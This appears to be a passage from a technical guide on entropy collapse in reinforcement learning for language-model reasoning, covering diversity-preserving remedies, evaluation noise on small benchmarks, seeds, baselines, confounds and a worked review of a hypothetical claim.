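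Inverse probability scaling estimates each outcome's probability from its frequency in a small group, so the estimates have high variance. In a group of eight, an outcome with a true probability of 1% is usually missing, and when it appears, its estimated probability is at least 12.5%. In Sinha and colleagues' tests on causal graphs, recovery ranged from 17.6% with groups of four to 43.9% with groups of 16. Larger groups did not reliably help, because very small estimates produce very large rewards. Setting a minimum of 0.2 for the estimated probability worked best with groups of 16 but worst with groups of 32.

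### When to change the target

A developer can tell whether the target or the training path is at fault for low diversity by sampling the reference model, keeping its correct responses, and grouping them by answer or method. If the trained model's correct responses fall into the groups in about the same proportions, training has preserved the reference model's variety, and only a new target will add more. If the reference model's correct responses split 75 to 25 between two groups and the trained model's split 99 to 1, the training path is at fault. One update per batch or rehearsal of stored correct responses is then a better first attempt than a new target, because neither gives extra reward to rare responses.

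Redesigning the target makes most sense when a task has many valid outcomes, the user wants most of them, and the checker is hard to exploit, as in proposing molecules or competing hypotheses. Inverse probability scaling suits tasks where a program can recognise identical outcomes, and MARA suits short outputs whose probabilities are meaningful. If the user wants particular proportions, such as a fixed mix of topics in synthetic data, *MaD-RL* (2026) offers rewards that steer a chosen attribute of the responses towards a specified distribution.

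For mathematics problems with a single answer and long solutions, slowing the fall in entropy is the safer choice. Li and colleagues' rehearsal is also worth trying. They recommend applying it only to prompts that the starting model solves in all eight attempts, which made up 8% of the prompts in their database experiment. With this restriction, pass@16 on Bird was 73.5%, compared with 67.7% for GRPO. Applying both the reward and the divergence to every prompt raised pass@16 to 76.6%, but single-answer accuracy fell to 57.4%, compared with 58.5% for GRPO.

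## Judging whether a remedy worked

A remedy for entropy collapse can keep entropy high without improving the model, so a better entropy curve is not enough reason to adopt it. Judging the remedy also requires comparing the trained models with each other, but a typical reported gain of about two points is close to the noise on the usual benchmarks.

### The minimum comparison

A fair test trains two sets of models that differ only in the remedy. It needs:

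1. *The same start.* Use the same base model, prompts, length limit and reward.
2. *The same compute.* Count generated tokens as well as steps, because a remedy that lengthens responses uses more computation per step.
3. *The same stopping rule.* Fix the number of steps in advance, or pick checkpoints by their score on problems outside the test set.
4. *A tuned baseline.* Give the baseline as many trial runs as the remedy, including one with a single update per batch.
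5. *Several training runs.* Use at least three random seeds for each version.
6. *Pass@k at several k.* Report k = 1, 8, 64 and 256, for example, because a gain at one end can vanish at the other.
7. *Two sampling temperatures.* Test each model at its own best temperature, chosen on separate problems, and at a common one.

A remedy can act like a change of temperature, so it should be compared with the baseline at more than one sampling temperature. If the remedy only divided every logit by 1.2, the model would look more diverse than the baseline when both were sampled at temperature 1, but the baseline sampled at 1.2 would match it exactly. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that accuracy varied by up to 15 points with sampling temperature and by up to 8 with the computer cluster used. Both models should therefore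 also run on the same hardware and software.

*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) is a good example to follow. It compares GRPO with fine-tuning on the model's own correct responses, using the same prompts and three seeds, and reports paired confidence intervals and the share of truncated answers. GRPO led by 8 to 11 points whether or not it sampled more responses than the other method, so extra sampling doesn't explain the lead.

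### Noise on a 30-problem contest

AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model with a true accuracy of 22% answers each problem once, the standard error of its score (the typical distance between the measured and true scores) is $\sqrt{0.22 \times 0.78/30}$, or 7.6 percentage points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the problems as a random draw from a larger pool and splits this error into two parts. If $x$ is the model's chance of solving a problem, $n$ the number of problems and $K$ the number of answers to each,

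$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]}{K}\right)$$

The first term comes from the choice of problems and the second from sampling the answers. Averaging 32 answers per problem divides only the second term by 32.

How much averaging helps depends on the model. If a fully collapsed model solves each problem either always or never, the whole 7.6 points comes from the choice of problems, and averaging removes none of it. Ordinary models are less extreme. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that a beta distribution with parameters $p$ and $1-p$, where $p$ is the average accuracy, describes their chances of success well. Under that distribution, the choice of problems and the sampling of answers contribute equal variance, or 5.3 points each. Averaging 32 answers per problem cuts the sampling part to 0.9 points and the total to 5.4.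 Treating the 960 answers as independent would give 1.3 points, about a quarter of the correct total.

Comparing two models on the same problems removes much of the remaining error, because both tend to find the same problems hard. The gain still varies between problems. If its standard deviation across problems is 10 points, this variation contributes 1.8 points of error, and sampling from two models contributes 1.3. The standard error of the difference is then 2.3 points, and a reported gain of two points has a 95% confidence interval from −2.4 to 6.4. An 80% chance of detecting a true gain of two points would require about 300 such problems. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that runs these paired tests and accounts for repeated answers to the same problem.

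Many papers report only the spread of scores over repeated evaluations, which omits the uncertainty from the choice of problems. Entropy collapse makes this spread especially misleading. Miller warns against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, because that can turn sampling noise into larger differences between problems. Collapse has the same effect because it makes the model's answers less varied. Repeated scores then agree more closely, even though a test set of 30 problems is no better a sample than before.

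Choosing a checkpoint by its test score also biases that score upward. With 32 answers to each of 30 problems, the best of ten equally good checkpoints will score about 1.5 points too high on average. Averaging scores over checkpoints is safer and reduces noise. In one of Wang's examples, with 500 programming problems, averaging each problem's result over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between two training methods from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

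### Reported gains on re-test

Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested published models, running each small benchmark ten times and tuning the settings for each model. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. Three Open-RS models, trained from it with reinforcement learning, scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. Their developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. DeepScaleR, trained from the same DeepSeek model, improved clearly, to 37.0%. Its gain on AIME 2024 was 9.0 points at pass@1 but only 0.2 at pass@10.

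Ten evaluation runs are a sensible minimum for a benchmark of this size. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that even two sets of five runs can lead to different conclusions.

### Variation between training runs

Evaluating one trained model repeatedly does not show how much scores would vary between training runs. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO's scores on two mathematics benchmarks had standard deviations of 1.1 to 2.3 points over five training seeds. The difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 1.6 to 3.3 points, so chance could easily produce a two-point gain.

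*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) shows how this affects its own remedy, Cue-GRPO, which gives more credit to rarer correct solutions. The table shows Cue-GRPO's lead over GRPO on AIME problems, in points.

| Training seed | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.1 | +3.4 |
| 42 (main experiment) | +1.0 | +4.4 |
| 123 | −0.5 | +2.3 |
| Mean and 95% interval | +0.1 (−1.8 to 2.1) | +3.4 (0.8 to 6.0) |

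The main experiment suggests a gain in accuracy, but the other two seeds do not support it. Pass@256 improved with all three seeds, and most in the main experiment.

A gain of two points can be real. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared a method called VEPO with GRPO in six pairs of runs, and VEPO's average score over six benchmarks was 1.9 to 2.4 points higher in every pair. Against AEPO, a stronger baseline, VEPO's lead in pass@32 was only 0.4 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 1.1. The choice of baseline can therefore matter as much as the number of seeds.

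Judging whether a remedy works across training runs requires training more models, not just testing on more questions. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) pooled 21,342 question records to establish a gain of about one point for a vision-language model. Because the records came from two training seeds, they are strong evidence of a gain in those runs but weaker evidence that a new run would show one.

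### The same remedy in different papers

Clip-higher, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov were each introduced in one paper and used as a baseline in others. The table gives each method's average accuracy minus GRPO's in the same paper, in points. All the tests used 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, except DAPO's test of clip-higher, which used a 32-billion-parameter model and measured accuracy only on AIME 2024.

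| Remedy | Inventors | Jin and colleagues | Hao and colleagues | OPEFO paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip-higher | +2 | −1.0 | +0.5 | +4.3 |
| Clip-Cov | +1.8 | 0.0 | +1.5 | +5.2 |
| KL-Cov | +2.0 | −1.5 | +0.2 | +5.0 |

The three remedies show their largest gains in a paper by other researchers, *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (the OPEFO paper), which uses them as baselines. Against the same paper's GRPO with one update per batch instead of eight, however, Clip-Cov leads by only 0.6 points and KL-Cov by 0.4, and clip-higher trails by 0.3.

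The pass@64 gains that Jin and colleagues measured over GRPO with four updates per batch also shrink when the baseline is GRPO with one update. Clip-Cov then leads by 1.4 points and KL-Cov has no lead. A simple change to the baseline therefore produces much of the gain that both papers measured for these remedies.

The baselines also need settings that suit the task. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* ran its baselines at their default settings on one small Qwen model, with very little training data. Those defaults came from training on much larger datasets, so the comparison may understate how well the baselines can perform.

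Readers can find some errors in published tables with simple arithmetic. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the OPEFO paper reports average accuracies of 48.9% for Clip-Cov and 49.2% for KL-Cov, but the six scores in each row average about 50.3%. Both methods are therefore level with one-update GRPO, at 50.1%. The paper also reports a pass@8 of 46.9% and a pass@16 of 43.9% for its entropy bonus, but pass@k cannot fall as k rises if both are computed from the same samples.

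### Confounds and their checks

Most of these comparisons use Qwen models, and part of the gain over an untrained Qwen model can come from learning the expected answer format. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 39.6% on MATH-500 in tests by Hao and colleagues, 43.8% in tests by Jin and colleagues, and 64.3% in tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Hao and colleagues reported 78.6% after GRPO training, which is 39 points above the lowest of these baselines but only 14 above the highest. To check for this effect, researchers can test the base model with its best prompt, add a control run with random rewards, and repeat the comparison on another model family without retuning the remedy. Hao and colleagues repeated their comparison on a Llama and a Mistral model, and STEER still helped.

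If benchmark questions were in a model's training data, the model may score higher just by becoming more certain of answers it has memorised. Testing it on problems published after the base model's release can check for this. When Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested LIMR, a model trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it beat its base model by 10.0 points on AIME 2024 but scored 0.9 points lower than the base on AIME 2025. This difference suggests that the 2024 questions leaked into the training data but doesn't prove it, because repeated tuning on those questions could have the same effect.

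A remedy may help only because the model writes longer responses. Evaluators can check for this by reporting average length and the share of truncated answers, then comparing the models at an equal number of generated tokens. If responses average 2,500 tokens with the remedy and 2,000 for the baseline, pass@32 with the remedy uses as many tokens as pass@40 for the baseline. Raising the length limit for both models shows whether truncation caused the difference.

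Higher entropy may add varied wording or errors without adding solutions. In the OPEFO paper, an entropy bonus raised average accuracy by 2.3 points over eight-update GRPO but cut pass@32 on AIME 2024 from 59.8% to 50.1%. Verma describes a run without Clip-Cov in which entropy stayed high while accuracy fluctuated, and other runs in which low entropy accompanied useful sharpening. To check for real gains, one can count the methods among correct responses, resample any problem solved only by the model trained with the remedy, and see whether the baseline catches up at a higher sampling temperature.

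### A worked review

A hypothetical report claims that a remedy called X "prevents entropy collapse and improves reasoning". The evidence is one run with X and one with GRPO, both on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with eight updates per batch. Final entropy was 0.25 nats with X and 0.02 without. On AIME 2024, with 32 answers per problem at a temperature of 1, accuracy rose from 22% to 24% and pass@32 from 50.0% to 56.7%. The developers picked the best of ten checkpoints by AIME 2024 score.

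The entropy claim is believable, since a twelvefold difference is far larger than sampling noise would produce. The accuracy claim is not established, because the noise calculation above gives an interval from −2.4 to 6.4 points, which includes zero, even before allowing for differences between training runs. The pass@32 gain is two problems and could be luck, since a model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 48% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts.

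The reviewer therefore asks for three seeds, a one-update GRPO baseline, checkpoints chosen on separate problems, and a test on 1,000 newer problems. Across the three seeds, X beats eight-update GRPO by 2.3, 1.9 and 2.4 points (mean 2.2, interval 1.5 to 2.9). Its differences from one-update GRPO are +0.4, −0.3 and +0.5 points (mean 0.2, interval −0.9 to 1.3). When both models sample at temperature 1, X leads one-update GRPO by two points in pass@64, but when each uses its own best temperature, the lead is 0.3 points and changes sign between seeds.

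X controls entropy and improves on GRPO with eight updates per batch, but it has no demonstrated advantage over making one update per batch. A developer who can generate fresh responses for every update should make one update per batch and leave X out. X is worth testing further only where training has to reuse batches, and the first of those tests should use a second model family.
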